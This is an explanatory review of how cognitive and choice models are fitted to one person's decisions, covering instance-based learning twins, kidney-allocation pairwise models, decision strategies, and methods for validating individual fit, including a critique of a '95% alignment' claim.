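Somers and colleagues tried this kind of memory in the cognitive twin, their ACT-R assistant that picks party guests. They had no human data, so they built a simulated town of 200 agents (100 in an earlier version) who went to parties and rated one another. How much one agent liked another was a number from −1 to 1. After a party, that number moved part of the way towards the latest rating, as the value of the bus did in the simple learning model of Nadia.

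The researchers varied how fast the friendships changed and how noisy the ratings were. Liking moved 5% of the way towards each new rating in the slow setting and 75% in the fast one. The random part of each rating had a standard deviation of either 0.25 or 0.75. The simulation ran for two years, and the twin received only the last 1, 2, 4, 8, 26, 52 or 104 weeks of ratings. In a separate test, the researchers deleted ratings at random, leaving as few as 1% of them.

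To plan a party, the twin blended its remembered ratings into an expected rating for each candidate, invited the highest-rated one, and repeated this until the list was full. One version used only the host's ratings. Another also used the ratings of guests already on the list, so that the guests would get on with each other.

Where friendships changed fast, the twin gained little from more than two weeks of data, and two years of data did almost no harm, because old ratings had faded. Where friendships changed slowly, this fading was a handicap. The twin invited more of the host's friends as its record grew beyond a few weeks, and raising the decay from 0.5 towards 0.9 made the twin perform worse. The right rate of forgetting therefore depended on how fast the simulated world was changing, but the twin did not adjust its rate.

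Somers and colleagues called the twin "a simulation of a simulation" and did not assume that the town was realistic. The scoring is a more serious limitation for anyone who wants a reference model. The researchers measured the share of guests who were the host's friends and how well the guests liked one another, but not whether the twin invited the people the host would have invited. The twin's parties scored better than the simulation's own in every setting except the one with fast change and high noise. Higher scores are good if the aim is to plan better parties, but a delegate meant to reproduce its owner's decisions should not outperform its owner.

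### How much data one person needs

By 2024, Lebiere and colleagues were tracing real players of the Minecraft search-and-rescue game. They argue that a cognitive model can adapt to an individual with a small fraction of the data that machine learning needs. They tested this on one recurring decision, whether a player entering a room would treat every victim in the order they found them or treat the critical victims first. Critical victims were worth more points but would die halfway through the game.

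Each instance in the model recorded how many critical and non-critical victims were in the room, which strategy the player chose, how many points it earned and how long it took. The model predicted the strategy with the highest expected points per unit of time. It used the same parameter values for everyone (decay 0.5, noise 0.1, temperature 1 and mismatch penalty 1), so its predictions differed between players only because their histories differed.

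The model's accuracy rose from about 85% at the start to 100% after 20 to 25 decisions, with most of the improvement in the first 10 or 12. It started high mainly because of two advantages that did not depend on knowing the player. Some rooms held only critical victims, so the strategies led to the same choice and any prediction counted as correct. The researchers had also given the model a starting instance that made "critical first" look twice as good, and most players happened to prefer that strategy. When they removed both advantages, the model started at chance and still reached 100% after a couple of dozen decisions.

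However, the preference was easy to learn, since it involved two strategies and two features. The researchers compared the model with two simple rules, one predicting that the player would repeat their last choice and the other that they would make their most frequent choice. The frequency rule came close to the model, although it improved much less with experience. The experiment included no machine-learning model, so it does not test the claim about needing only a fraction of the data. It does show that a short record can be enough to learn a preference when somebody has already worked out what the decision is about.

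### Other models of users

In *Theory of Mind From Observation in Cognitive Models and Humans*, Nguyen and Gonzalez (2021) built an IBL model of an observer. As Lebiere and colleagues summarise it, the model observes an agent moving around a grid, predicts its next step and which goal it prefers, and can also predict false beliefs. The test for false beliefs is the Sally–Anne task, in which a character looks for an object where she left it, not knowing that somebody has moved it. A personal assistant could need the same ability to recognise that a user who walks to a closed station may prefer the train and not know about the closure.

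Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim's model in *CoAX* (2026) comes closer to fitting individuals. They studied how people interpret explanations of an AI's decisions. Participants saw five facts about, for example, a wine and guessed whether the AI had labelled it high or low quality. Some also saw how important each fact had been to the AI's decision, or how far each had pushed the AI towards or away from that decision.

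The researchers first asked 20 students to think aloud, and found that they differed in what they remembered. Some tracked the same few facts throughout, some attended to whichever facts the explanation emphasised, and others added up the influences for and against. The researchers wrote a version of the model for each strategy, collected answers from 335 other people, and chose the version that best fitted each person's answers in each session. They fixed the decay at 0.5 and fitted the other parameters to each participant, including the retrieval threshold, how sharply similarity falls off, and how many facts the person attends to.

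The cognitive model had a lower average error than three machine-learning stand-ins for the user in every condition. Among people who saw the pushes for and against, its negative log-likelihood per answer was 0.31, compared with 0.43 for the best stand-in. Part of this advantage comes from the model's flexibility. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each fitted parameter, its lead was small in two conditions, and it did worse than two of the stand-ins in the condition with the pushes. These figures measure how well the model fitted participants' answers, not how well it predicted held-out ones. For 14% of participants, the best-fitting version of the model was random guessing. A designer can expect some users' records to contain too little pattern to model, at least with the available strategies.

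### What the designer supplies by hand

The equations do not specify what an instance contains. The designer has to decide which features of the situation to record, how to measure similarity between situations, and what each outcome is worth.

Suppose it rained only on day 4, and we add weather to Ana's instances, with a similarity of 0 for the same weather and −1 for different weather, and a mismatch penalty of 1. If day 5 is dry, the memory of the wasted trip loses activation and B's value rises from 2.21 to 3.82, so the model predicts B. If day 5 is wet, B's value falls to 0.27. The model without weather predicts A either way. If Ana does pay attention to rain, that model will be wrong mainly on dry mornings. Errors that cluster like this are a sign that the model is missing a feature.

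Taatgen and colleagues describe a laboratory task in which the missing feature would be much harder to guess. Participants ran a simulated sugar factory and tried to keep its output at 9 tons a day. Each day's output was twice the number of workers minus the previous day's output, plus or minus up to one ton, within limits of 1 and 12. Eight workers would produce about 12 tons after a 3-ton day but only about 7 after a 9-ton day. A successful IBL model of the task stored the previous day's output in each instance. It hit the target 9 times in the first 40 trials and 14 times in the next 40, compared with 8 and 15 for people. Without the previous day's output, the model would have treated most of the variation in output from the same number of workers as random.

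Designers can find candidate features by asking people, as Bin Rawshan and colleagues did. Lebiere and colleagues describe examining a traced model to see which features most influence an individual's decisions. This examination can reveal features that don't matter to the person, but it can't reveal features the designer never thought of.

Similarity is harder to get right. IBL models often use a linear scale, on which equal differences count equally. If the scale for rain runs from 0 to 40 millimetres, the model treats a 2-millimetre drizzle as almost the same as a dry day, so it applies what it learned on dry mornings to drizzly mornings when Ana has already decided to avoid the mud. Gonzalez lists recognition, the step that depends on similarity, as one of the two least developed parts of the theory. Researchers still need to establish which similarity measures are psychologically accurate,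 and how the weights of features change over time and between contexts. Experts, for instance, rely on a few selected features while novices search more thoroughly, so the right weights for Ana in her first week may be wrong by her second year.

The other weak part is feedback, because outcomes often arrive late. If Ana gets a flat tyre on Friday, the gravel on route B may have damaged it on Tuesday. The designer has to choose a rule for dividing the blame among earlier actions. Nguyen and colleagues gave equal credit to every action since the last reward. Another method, borrowed from machine learning, updates the value of each step using the expected value of the next one. Gonzalez reports that IBL models using this second method learned much as people did across several tasks, but says that research comparing such rules is still at an early stage.

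The value assigned to an outcome matters most for alignment, and a mistake in it may not produce a wrong prediction. Ana's model counts minutes. If she enjoys the river on route B enough to give up a minute for it, B is worth 3.21 on day 5 and she will take it. A modeller who counts only minutes can get the same prediction by lowering her decay to zero, but would then mistake her liking for the river for a memory that never fades. An extreme fitted parameter can be a sign of this mistake. In *Extending ACT-R to Better Support Individual Differences*, Serdiuk and Ritter (2026) propose six new modules for the architecture, covering stable personal traits and value-based evaluation among other things, as part of a research plan for the next five to ten years. For now, the designer of an IBL model usually decides what counts as a good outcome.

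*AIBL* (Poovendran, Stocco and Bushnell, 2026) tries to remove part of this manual labour by replacing hand-picked features with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar inputs get similar lists. An IBL model can then take in text, images or purchase histories directly. On the machine-learning tasks where both were tested, the new version was 6 to 17 percentage points more accurate than ordinary IBL. These were tasks such as classifying text, so the gains don't show that the embeddings capture what a particular person finds similar. For example, the network might compute nearly identical embeddings for two emails about the same invoice, even if a user who is afraid of one of the senders finds them completely different.

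The system also has a partial check for missing features. When a new case is almost identical to a stored one but its outcome is more than two standard deviations from that case's past outcomes, the system keeps the two cases separate, since the difference may reflect something the embedding leaves out. The difference may also be due to chance, and the rule does not distinguish between the two explanations.

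In the basic equations, the recall probabilities always add up to 1, so the model produces a value for any option that has some instances, even if none of them is relevant. Poovendran and colleagues add a separate store for poorly matched cases and use these for prediction only after similar cases have turned up again. When a new situation matches past cases poorly, an assistant could likewise ask the user instead of guessing.

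No memory policy can supply experiences the person has never had. Taatgen and colleagues warn that instance learning is less suitable when the present problem is very different from the stored examples. Ana's commutes would not help a model predict which of two flats she will rent, or which of two patients she thinks should receive a kidney. People rarely make decisions like these and may never learn how the alternative would have turned out. A model of these decisions therefore has to represent how the person weighs the facts in front of them.

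## Learning a person's decision rules from pairwise choices

For a decision such as which of two patients should receive a kidney, a modeller can leave out memory processes and use a smaller model, restricted to the kinds of rules people are known to use. The modeller fits it to the person's choices between many pairs of described options. Cousins and colleagues built their kidney-allocation model this way and took many of their ideas about rules from interviews.

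### What people say they do

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the US public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). Participants discussed which facts about a patient should matter, then chose one patient from each of three pairs and explained their reasoning.

Half of them applied a threshold or some other non-linear adjustment to at least one fact. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of these three, comparing one child losing a parent with two, said that "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Four counted time on the waiting list only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Seven ignored differences they considered small.

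Participants also differed in how they combined the facts. One compared years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close. Others gave each patient points. Two participants facing the same difficult pair each fell back on a single fact, one on years of life gained and the other on time waiting, so they chose different patients.

A linear model, which multiplies each fact by a fixed weight and adds up the results, can't represent much of this. For example, it has to give a second dependent the same weight as the first. Three decisions per person are too few to fit a better model, and participants may have left out considerations they were unaware of or preferred not to mention. The interviews are therefore more useful as a guide to which rules a model should be able to represent than as data for fitting one.

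### Editing, then combining

Cousins and colleagues' model has two stages. In the first, an editing rule turns each feature of an option into a number. A rule can leave the feature as it is, ignore it, apply a threshold, or give each extra unit less weight than the last. The rule for one feature can also depend on the value of another. For example, years of life might matter only for patients without dependents. The second stage combines the numbers into a choice, such as by adding them up.

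Suppose Maya sits on a hospital committee and edits three features as follows.

| Feature | Maya's editing rule | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents | 1 if there are any, otherwise 0 | 2 dependents → 1.0 | 1 dependent → 1.0 |
| Extra decades of life | 0, 0.6 or 0.8 for one, two or three decades | 1 decade → 0 | 2 decades → 0.6 |
| Years waiting | 0.5 from five years onwards | 2 years → 0 | 6 years → 0.5 |
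| Total | | 1.0 | 2.1 |

The difference is 1.1, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives patient B a 75% chance of being chosen. Two more dependents for patient A would not change this, but if A had none, B's chance would rise to 89%. In practice, the modeller does not know the numbers in the second column and has to estimate them by fitting the model to Maya's choices.

### The axioms and the formula

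Cousins and colleagues also derive this form from five assumptions, or axioms, about the probability of choosing one option over another.

- **Complementarity.** The order in which the options appear makes no difference. If A has a 70% chance against B, B has a 30% chance against A.
- **Weak transitivity.** The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chance of A over B and the chance of B over C.
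- **Codomain span.** For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some possible rival against which the option would have exactly that probability. This is a technical condition that rules out gaps.
- **Noninteractive compositionality.** The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
- **Conditionally interactive compositionality.** This is a weaker substitute for the previous axiom. It applies only to changes that leave certain "context" features alone, so the context can alter how the other features count.

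The first three axioms imply that every option has a score of its own and that only the difference between scores matters. Adding the fourth splits the score into one part per feature:

P(A over B) = σ( [h₁(a₁) − h₁(b₁)] + [h₂(a₂) − h₂(b₂)] + … )

Here a₁ and b₁ are the two options' values on the first feature, h₁ is the editing rule for that feature, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the total into a probability. If the fifth axiom replaces the fourth, each h can depend on the context features. The axioms do not determine the exact shape of σ. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic curve, under which a 73% chance of A over B and a 73% chance of B over C imply an 88% chance of A over C.

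If every editing rule is linear and σ is logistic, the two-stage model reduces to logistic regression on the differences between the options. Comparing the two models therefore tests whether nonlinear editing rules improve the predictions.

The axioms are weaker than those of classical choice theory, but they still exclude some of what the interviewees described. For example, someone who ignores differences of less than three years on the waiting list would treat eight years and six as a tie, and six and four as a tie, but not eight and four. No scoring of individual patients can produce that pattern, because the two ties would require all three patients to have the same score. Codomain span also fails, strictly speaking, in an experiment where four features with three levels each allow only 81 different patients, so there the axioms motivate the formula but don't prove that it holds.

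Cousins and colleagues accept that people break such axioms. They say the axioms describe an ideal process, the one a person would prefer to follow without internal or external constraints. But they fit the model to people's actual choices, including their lapses. They acknowledge that such a model might align an AI with either the person's real process or an idealised version of it. This distinction matters if an assistant is to treat the model's output as a predicted choice.

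### The kidney-allocation test

The data came from two studies by Boerstler and colleagues, in which participants judged 60 pairs of patients a day for ten days. Study One had 15 participants and described patients by their dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. Study Two had 40 participants and used elderly dependents, years of life gained, years waiting, working hours after the transplant and obesity. Cousins and colleagues removed deliberately repeated pairs and sessions in which a participant failed an attention check. This left an average of about 383 answers per person in Study One and 330 in Study Two.

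The researchers fitted a separate model to each person using a random 70% of that person's answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times with new splits. Each editing rule could only rise or only fall as its feature increased. They also used part of the training data to select the one context feature that worked best for each person. They fitted one version of the model by minimising negative log-likelihood and another by minimising hinge loss, which penalises choices that fall on the wrong side of the model's dividing line or too close to it.

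They applied the same procedure to five simulated decision-makers with known rules, each of whom made 1,000 choices. These are the average accuracies on held-out choices for the two-stage model and most of its rivals.

| Model | Study One | Study Two | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, negative log-likelihood | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Two-stage, hinge loss | 90% | 89% | 89% |
| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
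| Bradley–Terry with neural-network scores | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Drift-diffusion | 89% | 88% | not run |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Single decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

On real people, the two-stage model did no better than logistic regression in Study One and one point better in Study Two, and the hinge-loss version did no better in either. In Study Two, logistic regression reached 89% and the Bradley–Terry baseline reached 78%. Both use the Bradley–Terry formula, but logistic regression computes the scores as simple weighted sums while the baseline uses a neural network, so the baseline's lower result is not evidence against the formula. The drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up until it triggers a choice, did no better than logistic regression even though it also used people's response times.

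The design of the studies limited how much a curved editing rule could improve on a straight line. Most features had only three levels, so the two could differ only in the relative size of two steps. For example, treating dependents as yes-or-no affects the comparison mainly when one patient has one dependent and the other has two, which happens in about 22% of random pairs. Even then, the prediction changes only if the other features are nearly balanced. The gain was larger, at four points, on the simulated decision-makers, whose data were known to contain thresholds and diminishing returns.

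In tests with 10 to 100 training choices, the two-stage model also needed fewer choices than the other models to reach high accuracy, especially on the simulated data. This could matter more for a personal assistant than an extra point of final accuracy, since few users would judge 60 pairs a day for ten days.

### One real participant and one simulated one

Cousins and colleagues looked closely at P4, a participant in Study One whose choices were harder to predict than most. The two-stage model correctly predicted 78% of P4's held-out choices, compared with 76% for logistic regression and 70% for a decision tree.

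In the fitted two-stage model, dependents and drinking mattered most to P4, and past crimes hardly mattered. The first dependent added far more to a patient's score than the second, so the rule was close to a yes-or-no check for having any dependents. Extra decades of life counted only if the patient had no dependents. The rules for drinking and decades of life also had thresholds for some numbers of dependents.

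Logistic regression identified which features mattered, but with one weight per feature it could not show the thresholds or the link between dependents and years of life. The decision tree predicted less accurately, but it did show that link and the yes-or-no treatment of dependents.

If P4 gave a typical number of answers, about 115 were held out each time, so a two-point lead amounts to two or three choices, which is weak evidence for the thresholds. However, a rule can be real without improving accuracy much, as with DM1, one of the simulated decision-makers.

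DM1 gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each who has waited more than six years. It then adds random noise to the difference in points and chooses a patient. The two-stage model recovered the jumps at the first dependent and after six years of waiting. It predicted 76% of DM1's choices, against 74% for logistic regression and 68% for the tree. Even though DM1's rule has two real thresholds, the model's lead was only two percentage points, the same as for P4.

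Recovery was less successful for DM5, which counts how many features favour each patient and picks the patient with the higher count. DM5 was the only simulated decision-maker for which the two-stage model did not beat both logistic regression and a neural network. The formula cannot fully represent DM5's rule because the rule does not give each patient a fixed score. For example, patient A can beat B on two features out of three, B can beat C on two, and C can beat A on two.

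Unlike DM1, P4 had no known rule to compare with the fitted one. Cousins and colleagues did not check the fitted rules against P4's own account, and they write that user studies are still needed to validate the model's interpretability.

### Different rules, same choices

A model can predict a person's choices correctly while getting the rule wrong. Suppose options have four yes-or-no features with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1. Someone who adds up the weights will always choose the option that wins on the most important feature that differs, because each weight is larger than the sum of the smaller ones. Someone who checks the features in order of importance and stops at the first difference, a rule called take-the-best, will make the same choices.

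Banavar and Bansak (2026), in *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, inferred people's strategies from choices about immigrants, political candidates and climate policies. They first tested their method on simulated people. Without noise, it identified take-the-best users almost perfectly, and with 20% noise it was right 81% of the time. But it confidently classified simulated people who added up very unequal weights as take-the-best users. It also classified most of those who chose at random as people who count the features in each option's favour.

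Take-the-best was the most common classification among the real participants. To test whether this reflected how people were thinking, Banavar and Bansak used response times, which had played no part in the classification. In one condition the two options differed on every feature, and in the other they tied on one to three of the six. A tie on the top feature forces a take-the-best user to go on to the next one, while someone who adds up all the features has to read every one anyway. As this predicts, ties slowed only the people classified as take-the-best users. This is good evidence that many of them were using something like that rule, although it doesn't confirm any one person's classification.

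### Choosing pairs that separate the rules

A modeller can learn more from choices by selecting pairs on which the candidate rules disagree. In *Neural Signatures of Rational and Heuristic Choice Strategies*, adding up weighted features predicted 80% of participants' choices and take-the-best predicted 71%, but the two rules made the same prediction on 61% of trials. On the rest, weighted adding was right only 60% of the time and take-the-best only 40%. Overall accuracy obscured this because it included the trials on which the rules agreed.

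A useful test for P4 would use two pairs of patients that differ only in the number of dependents. In the first pair, patient A has one dependent and patient B has none, but B drinks less. In the second, A has two dependents and B has one, and everything else is the same. A linear model must give the same prediction for both pairs, because A and B differ by the same amounts in each. If P4 treats dependents as yes-or-no, the extra dependent should help A in the first pair but not in the second. P4 would have to judge several versions of these pairs, since people don't always repeat their answers.

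Even a clear result would leave some doubt about the process behind P4's choices. P4 might check only whether there are any dependents, or might count them and care much less about the second. Because the options have only zero, one or two dependents, both processes could produce the same answers.

### Watching people decide

To see more of the process, researchers can record which information people look at. An information board hides the facts behind closed boxes on a screen. In the version used for *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, participants could read a box's contents only while they held down the mouse button on it. The record shows what they read, in what order, and when they stopped.

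*A new task format for investigating information search and organization* describes the search patterns that different decision rules predict. Someone using take-the-best should compare both options on one feature at a time and stop at the first difference. Someone adding up weighted features should tend to read through one option and then the other, using nearly all the information.

People may also open boxes they don't need. In the *Neural Signatures* experiment, participants opened an average of 4.7 boxes out of 6, and the number did not correlate significantly with which rule fitted their choices better. The researchers suggest that this was partly because opening a box was easy and free. A modeller could charge for each box, but this might push people towards simpler rules.

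Eye tracking disturbs the decision less because it lets people read an ordinary display. A feature P4 never looked at can't have influenced the choice through the display. But looking at a feature doesn't prove that P4 used it, because people can fixate on something without taking it in, as *Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* points out.

Eye movements and response times can also help fit the model. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, had 30 people choose between mobile phone contracts. Like Cousins and colleagues, they scored each option by adding up one value per feature, then used the Bradley–Terry formula. They also assumed that slower decisions meant the options were closer in value and that people looked longer at features they cared about. They report that the additional data brought the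 models closer to participants' preferences. But a modeller who uses gaze data to fit the weights cannot also use that data as independent evidence that the weights are right.

### Asking the person

The easiest check is to show people the fitted rule and ask whether they recognise it. The reliability of their answer depends on how well they can report how they make decisions. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films described by nine features, then report how much each feature had mattered and whether they had used each of three shortcuts, such as relying on a single feature.

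Participants' reported weights agreed well with the weights a model estimated from their choices, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. They were less accurate about their method, as only 35% to 47% correctly reported the whole combination of shortcuts they used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Other people who saw all of a participant's choices, and were paid for accuracy, were less accurate about both the weights and the shortcuts, so participants probably knew something about their decisions that was not apparent from their choices alone.

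This suggests that P4 could say fairly reliably whether dependents mattered more than past crimes, but less reliably whether dependents worked as a threshold. The kidney interviews also suggest that people have trouble describing their method. Most participants said that they assigned weights to features, but they could give only relative weights, not precise ones. Some also confused the strategy they had used with the one they would recommend as policy.

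To score people's reports, Morris and colleagues had to treat the fitted model as the truth, and that model left out interactions between features. A participant who truthfully said "years of life matter only if there are no children" would have counted as partly wrong. When P4's account conflicts with the fitted rule, either could be wrong, so the modeller needs P4's choices on new pairs for which the account and the rule make different predictions.

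## Measuring how well the model fits one person

A person's choices on new problems can show which rule they follow and whether a model predicts them well enough for an assistant to rely on it. Evidence about people in general is not enough to judge how well a model predicts one person. Gonzalez observes that researchers often compare models with human behaviour only on average, and argues that they should evaluate models person by person and on several criteria.

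A model can fit a group's average well and still be wrong about every person in it. Suppose ten commuters each give up the bus for good after one terrible trip, but on ten different days. The share still taking the bus falls gradually, so a model in which everyone slowly loses faith in the bus would fit the average, even though each person quit abruptly.

### Held-out choices and simple baselines

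The modeller starts by holding out some of the person's choices. A random selection works if the order of the choices doesn't matter, as with pairs of kidney patients. The order does matter for Nadia's commute, because her choice on Thursday reflects what happened on Wednesday. A model fitted to Thursday's choice therefore has an unfair advantage when it predicts Wednesday's. In that case, the modeller should fit the model to the early choices and test it on the later ones, or predict each choice before adding it to the record, as in model tracing. The modeller also has to make decisions about the model, such as whether to include the weather, before the test, because otherwise the held-out choices become part of the fitting.

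The resulting accuracy means little without a baseline. Suppose Nadia took the bus on 80 of 100 held-out mornings. A model that predicts 84 of the 100 correctly does much better than a coin toss, but only slightly better than always predicting the bus, which gets 80. Three baselines are easy to compute.

| Baseline | What it predicts | What a model shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual option | The option she chose most often in the fitting data | It captures some of the occasions when she departs from her habit |
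| Last choice | Whatever she did the time before | It captures more than the fact that her choices come in streaks |
| Average person | The output of the same model fitted to other people | Fitting it to her was worth the trouble |

The modeller should also compare average negative log-likelihoods, where lower is better. A model that gives the bus an 80% chance every morning averages 0.50 per choice, against 0.69 for a coin toss. Another model could get the same 80 mornings right and score lower because it was less confident on the mornings when she took the train. Its confidence would help an assistant decide when to ask her before booking.

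### Letting the model run on its own

Accuracy on the next choice can overstate how well a model fits a person, because every prediction starts from what the person actually did. If Nadia changes transport on one morning in ten, the last-choice rule is right 90% of the time. But if the rule generates a month of commuting from its own previous choices, it will choose the same transport every day.

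The modeller can catch this kind of failure by simulating the fitted model. The simulated Nadia faces the same delays as the real Nadia, but makes her own choices and learns from the results. Because her choices are partly random, the modeller runs the simulation many times and checks whether the simulated records resemble the real one, for example in how often she takes the bus and how soon she returns to it after a delay.

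*Toward Personalized Deceptive Signaling for Cyber Defense Using Cognitive Models* (Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2020) uses simulations to show that an IBL model needed to remember its own expectations to match people's behavior. Participants played attackers in a computer security game. They selected a target, sometimes saw a true or false warning that it was monitored, and then attacked or withdrew. The model stored both the outcomes it expected and the actual outcomes, so a simulated player that expected to win became more likely to expect another win. Simulated players attacked about 79% of the time, as people did, and varied from one another about as much as people did. When the model didn't store its expectations, they attacked about 49% of the time.

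That test compared a simulated population with a real one. In a later paper, *Personalized Model-Driven Interventions for Decisions From Experience* (2024), Cranford, Lebiere and colleagues also examined individuals' choices from trial to trial, which is closer to what a reference model needs.

### Parameter recovery

A model can predict well even if its fitted parameters are wrong. In the simple learning model, a learning rate of 0.5 and a β of 5 gave Nadia a 73% chance of taking the train after the late bus. A learning rate of 0.3 leaves the bus's value at 0.42, closer to the train's 0.50, but with a β of 12.5 the model again predicts 73%. The first pair of parameters describes someone who reacts strongly to one bad trip, and the second describes someone who reacts less but chooses the higher-valued option more consistently. The two pairs make different predictions after other trips, so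 a longer record will usually distinguish them, but nobody can tell in advance how long it has to be.

Parameter recovery tests how accurately a model's parameters can be estimated from the number of choices one person made. The modeller invents a person with known parameter values, simulates as many choices as the real person made, fits the model to those choices and compares the fitted values with the true ones. After doing this for many invented people, the modeller can calculate the correlation between true and fitted values for each parameter.

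Parameters of the same model can differ in how well they are recovered. In *Reward‐specific learning parameters change across normative adolescent development* (2025), a study of young people playing a gambling task, recovery was good to excellent for all parameters but one, whose correlations between true and fitted values ranged from 0.59 to 0.67. At a correlation of 0.6, the fitted values account for only 36% of the variance in the true ones.

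If a parameter can't be recovered from simulated data, an assistant shouldn't use it to draw conclusions about its user. Successful recovery is weaker evidence for using it, because the simulated people follow the model exactly, unlike real people.

### Fitting a person alone or with others

The most direct way to estimate Nadia's parameters is to fit them to her choices alone. But if her record is short, a few odd mornings can shift her estimated learning rate to almost any value. At the other extreme, the modeller gives everyone the same values. *Making Predictions Without Data* (Bugbee and Gonzalez, 2022) does this for a task in which people pump up a balloon for points and lose them if it bursts. Individual differences can then come only from different experiences and from chance.

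Hierarchical fitting is a compromise. It estimates each person's parameters together with the average and spread of those parameters across the group, and uses the group to steady the individual estimates. In a simple case, the result is a weighted average:

estimate = w × own value + (1 − w) × group average

w = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance of the own value)

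Suppose learning rates in the group average 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the estimate from Nadia's choices alone is always 0.7. The table assumes that quadrupling the number of choices halves the standard error of that estimate.

| Nadia's record | Standard error of her own value | Weight on her own value | Hierarchical estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 choices | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
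| 200 choices | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 800 choices | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.62 |

For most people this is an improvement, because an extreme value from 50 choices is usually due to noise. But if Nadia's learning rate really is 0.7, the hierarchical fit places her much closer to the average than she is. With a β of 5, it predicts a 65% chance that she will take the train after the late bus, when the true chance is 83%. Developers who use this fit to model individuals are still partly modeling the average user, and the effect is largest for the people who are least like that average.

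The modeller can fit Nadia both ways and compare how well each fit predicts her held-out choices. Who is in the group also matters. If they are students who volunteered for a laboratory experiment, there is little reason to pull a middle-aged commuter's estimates towards theirs.

### The consistency limit

Even a perfect model will make errors if the person doesn't always repeat their choices. Researchers can estimate the size of this effect by asking the person the same questions twice.

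Suppose that on every question Nadia has a favourite answer, which she gives with probability p, independently each time. She repeats herself if she gives the favourite twice or the other answer twice, so her repeat rate is

r = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2r − 1)) / 2

If a person repeats 85% of her choices, the probability p that she picks her favourite option is (1 + √0.70)/2, or about 0.918. The best any model can do is always predict that option, so the consistency limit is about 92%. A model that scores 90% can improve by only about two percentage points.

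This calculation assumes that every question is equally noisy. If she instead always gives the same answer to 70% of the questions and chooses at random between the two answers on the rest, she still repeats 85% of her choices (all of the 70% and half of the other 30%), but the best possible accuracy falls to 85%. Other mixtures fall in between, so a repeat rate of 85% puts the limit somewhere from 85% to 92%.

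The repeat rate is hard to measure. With 40 repeated questions, an observed rate of 85% has a standard error of nearly 6 points, and one standard error either way puts the equal-noise limit between about 88% and 95%. If Nadia remembers her first answer and sticks to it, the rate will be too high. The limit also applies only to models with the same information. Some of what looks like noise may be tiredness, and a model that included how she had slept could exceed the limit. The method doesn't work for learning tasks, because the person has more experience by the second time a situation comes up.

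### How little 100 choices can show

Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 held-out choices right. The standard error of that accuracy is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points, so the model's true accuracy for this person could easily be 85% or 95%.

Testing two models on the same choices helps a little, because only the choices on which they disagree affect the comparison. If they disagree on 10 of the 100, and one is right on 6 of those and the other on 4, the first leads by 2 percentage points, but the standard error of that lead is still about 3 points. At that rate of disagreement, the modeller would need about 1,000 held-out choices for a 2-point lead to reach two standard errors. If Nadia commutes on 220 mornings a year, collecting them would take more than four years.

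Researchers can detect such leads by pooling data from many people. With 100 choices from each of 100 people, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points. A study can therefore establish that one model is slightly better on average, even if no one can tell which is better for Nadia.

### The 95% figure

In June 2026, Gonzalez gave a much-simplified account of how well cognitive models predict individuals' choices in *The Next Generation of AI Won't Replace Humans*, an article for Carnegie Mellon (Bittel, 2026). She said that a model may start at little better than chance, but that in some controlled tasks, after a few dozen decisions, her group's models have achieved "up to 95 percent alignment" with the individual. "Alignment" here means agreement between predicted and actual choices. The article does not name the studies, the tasks or any baseline.

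The figure probably comes from earlier experiments rather than Gonzalez's latest papers. The 2026 entries in Carnegie Mellon University's *Selected Publications* include *Toward Complementary Intelligence*, a framework for human–AI teams, and Gonzalez's direct reply to *Human–AI complementarity needs augmentation, not emulation*. Both contribute to a debate about how to design AI.

The closest published result comes from the Minecraft search-and-rescue study by Lebiere and colleagues. When the model predicted which of two strategies a player would choose, its accuracy could start at chance and still reach 100%. In the main analysis, though, a frequency rule that predicts the player's most common choice came close to the model's accuracy. The model had the advantage of being more sensitive to the situation. Its accuracy was at chance when its expected values for the two strategies were nearly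 equal and rose as they moved apart, while the frequency rule showed this pattern much more weakly. Perfect accuracy also implies that the players had become perfectly consistent, and few people are that consistent about most things.

The security game is a second candidate, and Gonzalez worked on this one. Cranford and colleagues traced 100 people through four rounds of 25 trials, and also updated the model's memory with a guess at what each person had expected. Average agreement between the model and the person was 86% in the first round, 91% in the second, 90% in the third and 87% in the fourth. It was already 83% on the first trial, before the model had any information about the individual.

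Most of that agreement can be reached without a cognitive model. People attacked on about 79% of trials, so a rule that always predicted an attack would have been right that often, and the model beat it by about 7 to 12 percentage points. Predicting each person's most common action would have done at least as well as that rule over the whole game, so the model's lead over this personal baseline was probably smaller. Some trials were also easy, because under this version of the rules a target without a warning was always safe to attack.

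The 0.95 in the paper is instead the r² between each person's overall attack rate and the attack rate of the model that traced them. A model can match someone's rate without predicting their choices. If a person and a model each attack on a random 80% of trials, their rates match, but they agree on only 68% of trials.

An "up to" figure can also reflect luck. If a model's true accuracy were 88% for everyone, it would correctly predict all 25 choices for about 4 people in 100 by chance. A model that uses only the questions can predict a person's choices 95% of the time only if that person would make the same choice at least 90.5% of the time when asked the same questions again.

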